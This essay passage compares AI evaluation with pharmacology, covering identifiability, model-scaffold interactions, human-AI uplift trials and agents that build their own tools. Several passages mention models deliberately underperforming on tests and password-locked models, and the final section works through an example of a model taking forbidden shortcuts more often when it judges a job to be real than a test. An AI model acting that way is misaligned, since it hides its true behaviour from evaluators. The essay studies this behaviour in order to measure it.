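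The scoring may account for some of this loss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it. A doctor who leaves routine follow-up advice out of a written plan might still give it to the patient.

### When the agent does the work

A user who has to understand, judge and apply a model's advice can lose some of its benefit at each stage. An AI agent that carries out the task itself skips most of those stages.

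Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied this with CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents rerun the code behind scientific papers to reproduce the results. The best agents had reached nearly 100%, so the researchers ran a small experiment to test whether people would benefit from using agents. Five evaluators tried to reproduce results from 20 papers outside the benchmark, each working on five papers by hand and five with an agent running GPT-5.4.

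Sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions by hand reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. The agent needed no human help after the initial setup in 19 of its 25 sessions. It had instructions to stop and ask after two or three failed attempts at a problem, so people mostly stepped in when it was stuck.

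The five evaluators also wrote the paper and had experience of this kind of work, so other researchers might save less time. Nadgir and colleagues did not check whether the reproduced results were correct. Their figure measures speed, so it can't be compared directly with the accuracy lost in the medical trials. If a user doesn't notice an agent's mistake, it reaches the result in full, just as a correct answer would.

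### Why are some losses larger than others?

Trials that randomly vary one feature give the best evidence about causes, but there are few of them. The strongest, by Breda and colleagues, shows that an interface that asks questions gets more of the necessary information into the conversation. The order in which the doctor and the AI work seems less important. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, although doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports substantial gains in accuracy both for doctors who consulted an AI during their reasoning and for those who did so afterwards.

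The evidence on task type is weaker because it comes from comparing separate trials. Beginners in the two biology studies used models of about the same age, and the gains were much clearer for computer tasks than for laboratory work. This makes sense if written advice can supply knowledge but not manual skill. However, the trials also differed in their participants, time limits and measures of success.

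Training and practice have less consistent effects. Everyone in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training with language models, and on the one task where the researchers could check, heavier use of the models did not predict success. Longer experience can change how much advice people accept. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists still rejected about half, while others accepted almost all. A single uptake figure would have described few of these radiologists and been out of date within two years.

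Accepting more of an AI's advice is not necessarily an improvement, because it also means accepting more of its mistakes. Goldsmith-Pinkham found no change in patients' death rates. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the AI displayed a visual explanation of its reasoning. Absorbing more of a tablet's one active ingredient has a predictable effect, but a chatbot delivers good and bad advice together, so an evaluator needs to measure how much of each the user accepts.

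## Can test results tell capability and delivery apart?

When people do badly with a chatbot, the model may be weak, or it may be strong but the deployment delivers little of its capability to them. An evaluator who sees only the final success rate can't tell which. Pharmacologists face the same problem with drugs and treat it as a question of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value.

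### Two drugs with the same curve

Suppose researchers give patients tablets of two drugs and record only the effects. One drug is well absorbed, with F = 0.5 and an EC50 of 1 mg/L. The other is more potent but poorly absorbed, with F = 0.25 and an EC50 of 0.5 mg/L. As in the earlier example, patients take a dose every 10 hours and have a clearance of 5 litres per hour.

| Dose | Concentration of the well-absorbed drug | Concentration of the potent drug | Effect of either drug, as a share of Emax |
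|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 1 mg/L | 0.5 mg/L | 50% |
| 200 mg | 2 mg/L | 1 mg/L | 67% |
| 400 mg | 4 mg/L | 2 mg/L | 80% |

The effects match at every dose. To see why, let x be the concentration that would result if the whole dose reached the blood. The actual concentration is then F × x, and the Emax formula (with h = 1 and E0 = 0) becomes:

E = Emax × x / (x + EC50 / F)

F and EC50 appear only as a ratio, which is 2 mg/L for both drugs. A trial with a million patients would measure that ratio very precisely but provide no information about F.

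Suppose people using a model succeed at 35% of their tasks, and a task succeeds only if the user describes it fully and the model then solves it. The model could be solving 70% of fully described tasks while users describe half of their tasks fully (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), or it could be solving 50% while users describe 70% fully. An interface that got users to supply every missing detail would raise the success rate to 70% in the first case but only to 50% in the second.

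*Parameter Identifiability of Fundamental Pharmacodynamic Models* (Janzén, Bergenholm and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes structural identifiability, which depends on the equations and on what researchers measure, from practical identifiability, which depends on the quality and amount of data. More data helps only with practical problems. The researchers fitted the operational model to data on AZD1305, a heart-rhythm drug, and tried to estimate both the receptor density (R) and the density of occupied receptors that produces half the maximum response (K_E). The estimates were 1.1 and 0.753, with standard errors of 252 and 173. Only the ratio of R to K_E, called τ, was identifiable, and estimating it directly gave 1.55 with a standard error of 0.16.

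The two versions of the model fitted the data about equally well and implied almost the same Emax and EC50. A model with unidentifiable parts can therefore still make good predictions, as long as nothing changes the balance between those parts. A company that knows only its 35% success rate can predict next month's rate if its product and users stay the same, but it can't predict the benefit of a better interface. The huge standard errors in the AZD1305 case were a warning, but Janzén and colleagues show that standard errors can also look reasonable when a quantity is unidentifiable, so it is safer to check the equations before fitting them.

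### How pharmacologists separate the parts

A blood sample would distinguish the two drugs in the table, because at every dose one concentration is twice the other. But even a complete record of the concentration after a swallowed dose may not reveal F. *Classical structural identifiability methodology applied to low-dimensional dynamic systems in receptor theory* (White, Rottschäfer and Bridge, 2023) gives two sets of values that produce exactly the same curve for the amount of drug in the blood. F is 0.35 if the body absorbs the drug quickly and removes it slowly, and 0.98 if the two rates are swapped.

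Injecting the drug into a vein removes this ambiguity because it bypasses absorption. Comparing injected and oral doses can also give F without blood samples. To produce half of the maximum effect, the well-absorbed drug in the table needs 100 mg by mouth or 50 mg by injection, so its F is 50 / 100 = 0.5. The potent drug needs 100 mg by mouth or 25 mg by injection, so its F is 0.25. This method avoids the mistake of dividing the effects by dividing doses that have equal effects.

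A model can remain unidentifiable even with data from both injections and tablets, as Janzén and colleagues describe for the heart drug ivabradine and its breakdown product. Researchers had to fix one of the volumes in that model or simplify its structure to make it identifiable. Researchers with no concentration data at all may borrow values from earlier work, as *Machine-learning and mechanistic modeling of metastatic breast cancer after neoadjuvant treatment* did for a drug's elimination rate and volume of distribution. The resulting estimate of the drug's efficacy depends on how accurate the borrowed values are.

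Another solution is to measure something else, or to measure the same thing again at another time. *Leveraging mathematical models to predict and control T-cell activation* examined eleven models of how immune cells respond to a signal. Seven of them had no identifiable quantities when only the EC50 was measured. Adding a second kind of measurement made several quantities identifiable in six of those seven. *Minimally sufficient experimental design using identifiability analysis* found that a combined PK/PD model could not be calibrated by measuring how much of its target a drug had occupied in a tumour on only one day. Measuring this on a second day removed the structural problem.

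*Integrating Experimentation and Quantitative Modeling to Enhance Discovery* distinguishes "sufficiently informative data" from "lots of data". For a drug, informative data cover effects from minimal to nearly maximal, and show how the effect begins and fades. An AI evaluator would likewise learn more about how a model responds to compute from a few hundred runs at each of five token limits than from thousands at a single limit.

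### Is there an injection for AI?

The nearest counterpart to a blood sample is a transcript of the user's conversation with the model. In the 35% example, an evaluator could read the transcripts and count how many contained a full description of the task. That share, 50% or 70%, would show which model was stronger. This works when experts can list the necessary facts in advance, as they can for many medical questions, but it would be much harder for an open-ended research project.

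Transcripts can also help when a benchmark has become too easy to separate models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tries to estimate a new model's capability in this situation by comparing transcripts of its work with transcripts from reference models that already have capability estimates. However, those earlier estimates also came from particular setups, so any weakness in them would carry over to the new model's estimate.

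The obvious counterpart to an injection is a laboratory test that runs the model without users, gives it every fact it needs, and elicits its best performance. But better elicitation may always reveal more ability. Suppose a model scores 35% in use and 70% in the laboratory. Delivery appears to preserve half of its ability. If someone then builds a scaffold that raises the laboratory score to 90%, delivery appears to preserve only 39%, although neither the product nor its users have changed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that models can also strategically underperform on tests. This would make the laboratory score too low.

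Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task can bring out abilities that prompts miss, but it can also teach the model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't by itself show that the ability was already there. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and both can improve afterwards. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training examples.

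The calculation uses the model's surprise at each correct answer, measured in bits. The surprise is 1 bit if the model gave the answer a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it gave a probability of one quarter. Suppose the surprise at five training examples, each measured before the model trains on it, is 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, or 8 in total. If the finished model averages 1 bit on new examples, five of those would total 5 bits, so the model has absorbed 8 − 5 = 3 bits. A large improvement from few absorbed bits suggests that the ability was mostly there already. The paper develops the idea with mathematical proofs and toy models, and an evaluator would still have to decide how many bits count as teaching.

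Researchers can also build test models whose ability they know in advance. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) cites work by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues on password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. If such a model scores 80% with the password and 20% without it, an elicitation method that reaches 65% without the password has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden points, though the 80% is itself only what the model scored in one setup. This is a useful test of the method, but the result may not carry over to ordinary models, whose abilities weren't hidden on purpose and may be harder or easier to bring out.

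None of these methods supplies the equivalent of a known whole dose. When pharmacologists can't inject a drug, they compare one tablet with another and report relative bioavailability. An evaluator can likewise name a reference setup and report how much better or worse other setups perform. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* makes a similar recommendation, that developers publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions.

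### When do the parts add up?

With several models and several setups, an evaluator can test whether the two contributions separate at all. The usual statistical model is:

logit(success) = model effect + delivery effect + interaction

The logit is the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. If the interaction is zero, one number describes each model and another describes each setup. Otherwise, a model's rank can depend on the setup.

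Even without an interaction, the evaluator can estimate how much better one model is than another, but not how much of a single score comes from the model. Adding 1 to every model effect and subtracting 1 from every delivery effect leaves all the predictions unchanged, much as halving both F and EC50 does for a drug. Someone therefore has to choose a reference setup and define its effect as zero.

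The best evidence that the contributions of model and scaffold can be added together comes from coding. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) gave each model and each scaffold one ability number, added the two and subtracted the difficulty of the task. They then predicted results for combinations of model and scaffold they had left out of the fitting. They measured accuracy as the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive method scored 0.930. A method with access to all the results, including those for the left-out combinations, scored 0.949.

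This result is impressive as prediction, but it is weaker evidence that models and scaffolds don't interact. A prediction based only on how often other agents solved each task, with no information about the model or scaffold, scored 0.852. In a related test, adding the two abilities scored 0.939, taking the larger of the two scored 0.937, and a version that let some models respond more strongly to scaffolds scored 0.939. A measure that barely distinguishes such different formulas could easily miss an interaction like the one in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace's 2026 comparison of five models in three scaffolds. Ge and colleagues also warn that additivity may fail as developers train models together with their own scaffolds.

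Many leaderboards lack the data to test for an interaction. In the data behind *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, the results for USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, cover 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so exactly one model ran in both scaffolds. The additive formula needs 14 numbers to describe those combinations (a baseline, 12 differences between models and one between scaffolds), so it can match their 14 average results exactly whether or not an interaction exists. Running each of the other 12 models in its missing scaffold would help, but adding more programming problems would not. Few of the combinations had more than one attempt at the same task, so the analysis also could not separate chance from a tendency of one model to do well on one task in one scaffold.

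Partly separating capability from delivery can still be useful. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* pooled nine benchmarks, estimated each model's effect after allowing for scaffolds and benchmarks, and compared the resulting rankings with those on four benchmarks outside the pool. Agreement averaged 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking models by a simple average of their scores gave 0.46. These figures are rough because each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, but they suggest that some of a model's advantage carries over to other benchmarks.

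### The verdict depends on the scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how the evaluator measures success. Suppose a new scaffold multiplies every model's odds of success by 1.5, which adds 0.405 to the log-odds.

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 4 | 0.405 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.405 |
| 90% | 93% | 3 | 0.405 |

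The scaffold helps all three models equally in log-odds, but it helps the middle one most in percentage points. Gains can also be equal in percentage points but unequal in log-odds. If one model rises from 50% to 60% and another from 80% to 90%, the second model's gain in log-odds is twice as large.

The choice of scale also affects how an evaluator should account for users. In the 35% example, capability and delivery multiply. If users describe only half of their tasks fully, a model that would have scored 80% falls to 40%, and one that would have scored 40% falls to 20%. The stronger model loses about 1.8 in log-odds and the weaker one about 1.0, so an evaluator who used the standard formula would report an interaction between model and users, even though users treated both models identically.

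The best scale therefore depends on the decision and on what happens between the model and the outcome. If a filter blocks a fixed share of requests, multiplying success rates makes sense. A hospital that wants to know how many more patients would get the right answer needs percentage points. A reversal in rank, where one model is ahead in one setup and behind in another, is more serious than a difference in gains, because switching between percentage points, log-odds and ratios can't remove it.

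### People alone, AI alone, and both together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a trial with three arms to measure how much AI helps people do harm. One group works alone with ordinary tools such as web search. The AI works alone on the same tasks. Another group works with the AI, through the interface that real users would have. If H, AI and HAI are the three results, the uplift ratio and synergy ratio are:

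U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

U is how many times better people do with the AI than without it. S is above 1 only if people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. The AI-alone arm also helps show whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

Suppose people alone succeed at 20% of tasks and people with AI succeed at 35%, so U is 1.75. If the AI alone scores 70%, S is 0.5, and much of the AI's ability is not reaching the outcome. If the AI alone scores 35%, S is 1, and a better interface may have less to offer. A trial without the AI-alone arm could not distinguish these cases, because U is the same in both. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues had all three arms, and its results imply a U of about 0.7 and an S of about 0.36.

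S, like the earlier ratios of scores, is not a bioavailability. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to vary the parts of a deployment most likely to increase harm, including user training, scaffolds, inference compute, fine-tuning and repeated practice. Varying these would show how much U and S depend on the setup.

U works badly when few people succeed without AI. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives a U of only 2, although it produces 100 times as many extra successes. The smaller increase could matter more for some dangerous tasks, but we can't tell that from U alone. A high baseline limits how large U can be. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, but U cannot reach 5 if more than 20% of people succeed without AI.

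If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. The flag makes sense if people truly could not do the task before, but a trial tests only a sample of people. If 1% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 37% chance that nobody in a control group of 100 will succeed, and a single success in the AI group would trigger the flag. Even if nobody in the control group succeeds, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Reporting H, HAI, and the difference between them with its margin of error avoids most of these problems.

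*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the search for a single number. After testing a protocol with volunteers, the researchers concluded that uplift is poorly defined unless one specifies who might cause harm and how. They recommend detailed description over statistical power because, they argue, regulators don't currently need one unambiguous answer. Such description helps locate where a model's help gets lost, as the conversations in Bean and colleagues' trial showed. But a description of a few volunteers cannot show how large the average loss is or whether it differs between models.

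### What a trial needs to record

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Several are directly relevant to separating capability from delivery. Researchers should keep the model version fixed, record which participants used the AI, and report the effect of being offered the AI separately from the effect of using it.

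The effect of offering people AI can differ greatly from the effect of using it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, points out that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Suppose 70% of the AI group and 20% of the control group use AI, and the AI group's success rate is 5 percentage points higher. The offer changed whether people used AI for only half of them, so the effect of using it on that half is about 5 / 0.5 = 10 points. This assumes the offer affects results only through use of the AI.

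The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface, apart from the AI assistance, to help isolate the AI's effect. Vaccaro and colleagues instead want the AI group to have the interface of the real product. If an app's layout or reminders help people regardless of the model, a trial with matched interfaces removes that benefit from the comparison, while a trial of the real product includes it.

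The guidelines and Vaccaro and colleagues disagree more sharply about the standard of proof. The guidelines recommend requiring p < 0.005 before researchers claim a new effect, because false positives could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and want lenient corrections for multiple tests, because overlooking a dangerous model could do more harm than a false alarm. Their argument is more persuasive for a trial meant to detect danger. A company advertising a benefit should probably have to meet the stricter standard.

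According to the guidelines, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a main effect. With two models and two scaffolds, a comparison of the models has half of the participants on each side. The interaction is the difference between the models under one scaffold minus the difference under the other. Its estimate relies on four groups, each with a quarter of the participants, which makes the variance four times as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the trial needs 16 times as many participants. Nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines improves research.

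### A worked design

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models, A and B, and two scaffolds. It runs each model in each scaffold, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* did with its Corral framework. It tests each combination twice, once with complete written requests and no users, and once with patients who write their own questions and decide what to do. Another group of patients gets no AI. The table gives invented success rates.

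| Condition | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, complete requests | 80% | 90% |
| Model B, complete requests | 60% | 77% |
| Model A, patients | 40% | 60% |
| Model B, patients | 45% | 65% |
| Patients without AI | 30% | 30% |

(The patients without AI are a single group, so their result is the same in both columns.)

Each comparison estimates something different:

| Comparison | Result | What it estimates |
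|---|---|---|
| A against B, complete requests, scaffold 1 | 80 − 60 = 20 points | A's advantage when the model has all the facts |
| Scaffold 2 against scaffold 1, any model, with or without patients | Odds multiply by about 2.25 | The scaffold's contribution |
| Patients against complete requests, model A, scaffold 1 | 80% falls to 40% | The loss from patients' questions and decisions together |
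| Patients with A against patients without AI, scaffold 1 | 40 − 30 = 10 points (U = 1.33) | The uplift from A |
| A's advantage with patients, minus its advantage without them, scaffold 1 | −5 − 20 = −25 points | How far the comparison of models depends on patients |

The scaffold's contribution is additive in log-odds, so one number describes it. The models' contributions aren't additive on any scale, because A is better with complete requests and B is better with patients. The hospital should choose B with scaffold 2, even though A would score higher on a benchmark.

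B may do better because it asks more questions, or because patients find its advice easier to follow. The hospital could find out by counting how many conversations contained all the necessary facts and asking patients afterwards what the chatbot had advised. These records would show how much of A's fall from 80% to 40% happened before the model's answer and how much happened after it.

Most of the cost is in recruiting patients, because the complete requests are cheap to run. To detect B's 5-point advantage among patients with 80% power, the hospital would need about 1,500 patients per model at p < 0.05, or about 2,500 at p < 0.005. It can split each model's patients between the two scaffolds without recruiting more, because B's advantage is 5 points with both.

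## What if capability and exposure influence each other?

Capability and delivery are easiest to separate when influence runs one way, from dose to exposure to effect. The doctor who halved the dose for a patient with kidney disease relied on this. With some drugs, influence also runs the other way, and pharmacologists have had to adapt their models to account for it. The same can happen with AI systems in several ways, some of which have no equivalent in medicine.

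### Drugs that change their own exposure

A monoclonal antibody is a manufactured protein that binds to one chosen target in the body, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. After it binds, the cell often takes in the drug and the receptor together and breaks them down, so the binding that produces the drug's effect also removes the drug. This is called target-mediated drug disposition. *Pharmacokinetic and Pharmacodynamic Modeling of Antibody-Drug Conjugates* (Glassman, 2025) credits Gerhard Levy with first proposing it in 1994. *Pharmacokinetics of monoclonal antibodies and Fc-fusion proteins* (Liu, 2017) cites an estimate that half of the antibodies on the market show it. The true share is probably higher, because researchers often study doses large enough to hide it.

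The body makes only a limited amount of the target. At a low dose, the target removes most of the drug. At a high dose, the drug has already occupied nearly all of the target, and the rest leaves by a slower route, so the concentration rises faster than the dose. Krause and Lowe (2014), in *Visualization and Communication of Pharmacometric Models With Berkeley Madonna*, simulate a theoretical antibody of this kind. If a patient received it as a steady infusion, their values would give:

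daily dose = 0.21 × C + 7.5 × C / (1.2 + C)

The daily dose is in milligrams, and C is the concentration of unbound drug in mg/L. The term 0.21 × C is ordinary elimination. The other term is removal by the target, which can't exceed 7.5 mg a day because the body makes only enough target to remove that much.

| Dose per 28 days | Concentration | Clearance | Fall in free target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 mg | 0.62 mg/L | 4.3 L/day | 34% |
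| 150 mg | 2.24 mg/L | 2.4 L/day | 65% |
| 300 mg | 17.6 mg/L | 0.6 L/day | 94% |

Doubling the dose from 75 mg to 150 mg multiplies the concentration by 3.6, and doubling the dose again multiplies it by nearly eight. The steady-state formula for ordinary drugs would predict a doubling each time, because it treats clearance as constant.

In this example, 1.2 mg/L is both a pharmacokinetic and a pharmacodynamic value. It is the concentration at which the target removes the drug at half the maximum rate, and it is also an EC50, because the amount of free target falls by half at that concentration. Glassman writes that efficacy and elimination are "often impossible to deconvolute" for antibody–drug conjugates, which are antibodies that carry a cell-killing drug. If the treatment works, it destroys cells that carry the target, so later doses produce a higher exposure than the first.

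Drug designers can use this link. *Mechanistic PBPK Modeling of Antibody–Drug Conjugates* describes studies in which weakening an antibody's binding reduced its loss in healthy tissue but preserved its uptake by the tumour.

The immune system can also lower exposure by making antibodies against the drug. Liu reports that 28% of 272 arthritis patients developed these antibodies during three years of treatment with adalimumab. The median drug concentration was 5 mg/L in one group of patients with antibodies and 12 mg/L in patients without them.

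### When the same concentration has different effects

Tolerance is a change in the body's response after exposure to a drug. *Phosphorylation-deficient G-protein-biased μ-opioid receptors improve analgesia and diminish tolerance* describes an experiment in which implanted pumps gave mice the painkiller fentanyl at a constant rate for a week. Afterwards, the mice needed about 11 times the dose for the same pain relief. The constant rate helped rule out changes in exposure as the explanation. In the Emax formula with h = 1, multiplying the EC50 by 11 means that a concentration that used to give half of the maximum effect now gives 1 / (1 + 11), or about 8%, of the maximum.

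Tolerance can also develop within hours. In *Duloxetine Inhibits Effects of MDMA ("Ecstasy") In Vitro and in Humans*, MDMA's effects on volunteers returned to baseline within six hours, while its concentration in their blood was still high. Researchers could not have predicted the effect from a blood sample without also knowing when the person had taken the drug.

Other drugs work largely through active metabolites, which are substances the body makes from them. Codeine relieves pain after an enzyme converts it to morphine, and some people convert it unusually quickly or slowly. *Are plasma drug concentrations still necessary?* (Simon and von Fabeck, 2025) points out that the codeine concentration doesn't predict pain relief in these people. The paper uses a test from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. If changing the dose would alter the effect even with the concentration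 held constant, the concentration can't account for the whole effect.

Pharmacologists often handle such complications by modelling exposure and effect together. *Pharmacokinetic pharmacodynamic modeling of analgesics and sedatives in children* calls estimating both at once the "gold standard", although researchers often estimate the pharmacokinetics first when the joint model is unstable. For target-mediated disposition, a full joint model includes how fast the body makes the target and how tightly the drug binds to it. Liu notes that researchers usually lack this information and have to use simpler models.

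A joint model also makes the exact boundary between its two halves less important. In *Multi-scale modeling of drug binding kinetics to predict drug efficacy*, Clarelli, Liang and colleagues (2019) count an antibiotic's entry into a bacterium as pharmacodynamic but call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". The same equation describes the drug's entry under either classification.

Joint modelling is most useful when the feedback follows a fairly stable rule and researchers can measure both quantities involved. AI evaluators can ask whether their cases meet these conditions.

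### People choose what to ask

In most of the user trials described so far, researchers chose the tasks. In everyday use, people choose what to ask according to what they think a model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that this can make a better model do worse in practice. They define a model's performance in use as:

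performance = sum over all questions of h(x | f) × t(x, f)

Here h(x | f) is the share of use that goes to question x when people use model f, and t(x, f) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In a benchmark the shares are fixed, so a model that correctly answers every question another model does, and some others too, can never score lower. In everyday use the shares depend on the model, so it could score lower.

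This example from mathematics comes from Vafa and colleagues, with numbers added. A narrow model can do only arithmetic. A broad model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. People with the narrow model soon learn its limits and ask it 100 arithmetic questions. People with the broad model see it solve hard calculus problems, assume it can solve easier ones, and ask it 100 questions of each type.

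| | Questions people ask the narrow model | Questions people ask the broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 100% correct | 33% correct |
| Broad model | 100% correct | 67% correct |

The narrow model scores 100% in use and the broad model scores 67%, although the broad model does at least as well on each set of questions. The broad model also gives 200 correct answers instead of 100, along with 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the two models are equally useful, and the broad model is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

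Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models in which one dominates the other, as long as the better model gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In the proof, people ask the better model only a question it fails and the weaker one only a question it can answer. Real users are unlikely to choose so badly, so experiments are needed to find out how often reversals happen.

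The researchers collected 18,972 survey responses about how seeing a model answer one question changed people's confidence in its answer to another. They used the responses to build a statistical model of people's beliefs, then scored eight AI models on how well the estimated beliefs matched their actual answers. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when correct and wrong answers had equal weight. When wrong answers had 99 times the weight, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 under the same weighting.

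This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it first appears. Because the score weights wrong answers so heavily, it is roughly people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, and it hardly depends on how many such questions there are. The estimated confidence in those questions was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. If GPT-4 made half as many mistakes as Alpaca, its users would still trust far fewer wrong answers. The models are also several generations old, and nobody in the survey was choosing questions for a real purpose.

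### Later evidence on users' beliefs

Later experiments support parts of the argument. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge AI by what humans find difficult. When an AI fails at a task that is easy for humans, people take this as strong evidence that it is bad in general, and may then use it too little.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. These beliefs strongly influenced whether people accepted the AI's output. Better grammar checking might therefore lead people to accept more travel plans, even if the plans were no better.

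In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found less support for the idea that failures on easy tasks are especially damaging. They showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use it for a chance to win $0.50. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may tolerate odd patterns of failure if they are easy to learn, and that both patterns in this experiment were easy to learn.

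None of these experiments gave people a stronger and a weaker model, let them choose what to ask each one, and compared the results. An evaluator could do this fairly simply by recording what people ask each model, then putting both sets of questions to both models, as in the table above. Comparing the two models on the same questions measures capability, while comparing one model's results on the two sets measures the effect of what people chose to ask.

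This is a form of joint modelling, and it would largely preserve the separation between capability and exposure. The evaluator would have to repeat it as users learned more about each model, because their questions would change. It would also miss tasks that people never brought to a model because they wrongly assumed it would fail.

### Models trained with their scaffolds

A scaffold can influence a model's weights if developers train the two together, whereas a tablet's coating doesn't alter the molecule inside it. Barbaste and colleagues give the example of Lingma SWE-GPT, a software-engineering model trained together with the sequence of steps it would follow in use. In the task reading, part of the "body" has then become part of the "drug".

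Antibody–drug conjugates are a useful comparison, because the antibody that targets the tumour is chemically attached to the drug that kills it. According to Glassman, pharmacologists can still measure the intact conjugate, the total antibody and the free drug separately, and their models often include all three.

A developer could do something similar by testing the weights from before joint training and the weights from after it, each in two scaffolds. The success rates in this table are invented.

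| Weights | Scaffold used in training | Unfamiliar scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 50% | 45% |
| After joint training | 75% | 55% |

Joint training adds 25 points in the familiar scaffold and 10 in the unfamiliar one, so 10 points carry over to a new setting. The other 15 are a statistical interaction, because they depend on keeping the model and its scaffold together.

Outside evaluators usually have only the released weights, so they would see only the bottom row. They could measure the 20-point gap between the scaffolds, but the developer would have to publish the missing row for them to learn that the familiar scaffold was only 5 points better before training. The missing row hardly matters to a buyer who will use the familiar scaffold anyway, but it matters much more to a company that plans to put the model into its own software.

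The gap may shrink if scaffolds become more alike. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same coding agents three months apart and found that they were copying each other. OpenAI's Codex, for example, had adopted the exact names that Anthropic's Claude Code uses for its hooks, the points where users can attach their own commands. A model trained in one scaffold might then have more of the features it relies on when it runs in another, though the researchers did not test this.

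### Agents that write their own tools

An AI agent can also change its own delivery while it works. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex lets the agent maintain a memory across sessions. Another system, Hermes, has a loop for improving its own "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular jobs.

Suppose an agent processes invoices. On its first job, it writes a program to read totals from scanned pages, and on later jobs it reuses and improves the program. Its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, although its weights haven't changed. A benchmark that deleted the agent's files between tasks would measure only the 50% rate. This resembles an antibody–drug conjugate whose exposure rises on later doses because earlier doses destroyed some of the target.

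The evaluator has an advantage over the pharmacologist here, because files are easy to copy. They could let two agents build up their own files, then run each agent with both sets:

| | Files written by agent A | Files written by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 65% |
| Agent B | 72% | 60% |

Agent A scores 8 points higher than agent B when both use A's files, and 5 points higher when both use B's. In ordinary use, where each agent has the files it wrote, A leads by 20 points, so most of its advantage comes from writing better files. Comparing the agents on the same files is close to the test that Simon and von Fabeck borrow from Pearl, since it holds the intermediate step constant and changes what came before it.

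Writing the files took skill, so it would be odd to credit them to delivery alone. An evaluator should report how well each agent works both with a fixed set of files and with files it wrote itself. The evaluator would need to repeat the whole sequence many times, starting with no files each time, because an early mistake in a program could affect every later job, and a different order of invoices could lead the agent to write a different program.

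### Models that respond to being tested

Patients may behave differently because they are in a trial, which is one reason researchers often hide who is receiving the real drug. The drug can't respond to being studied, but an AI model may be able to, because a test can contain clues that it is a test, such as an unusually neat problem or a company with an invented name.

Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 2% of the jobs it treats as tests and 10% of the jobs it treats as real. If it treats 80% of an evaluator's tests as tests, the evaluator will observe a rate of:

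0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

If the model treats only 5% of real jobs as tests, the rate in use will be 9.6%, even if the weights and scaffold are identical in testing and in use. This example concerns propensity, but the same problem affects measures of capability if a model deliberately does badly on tests.

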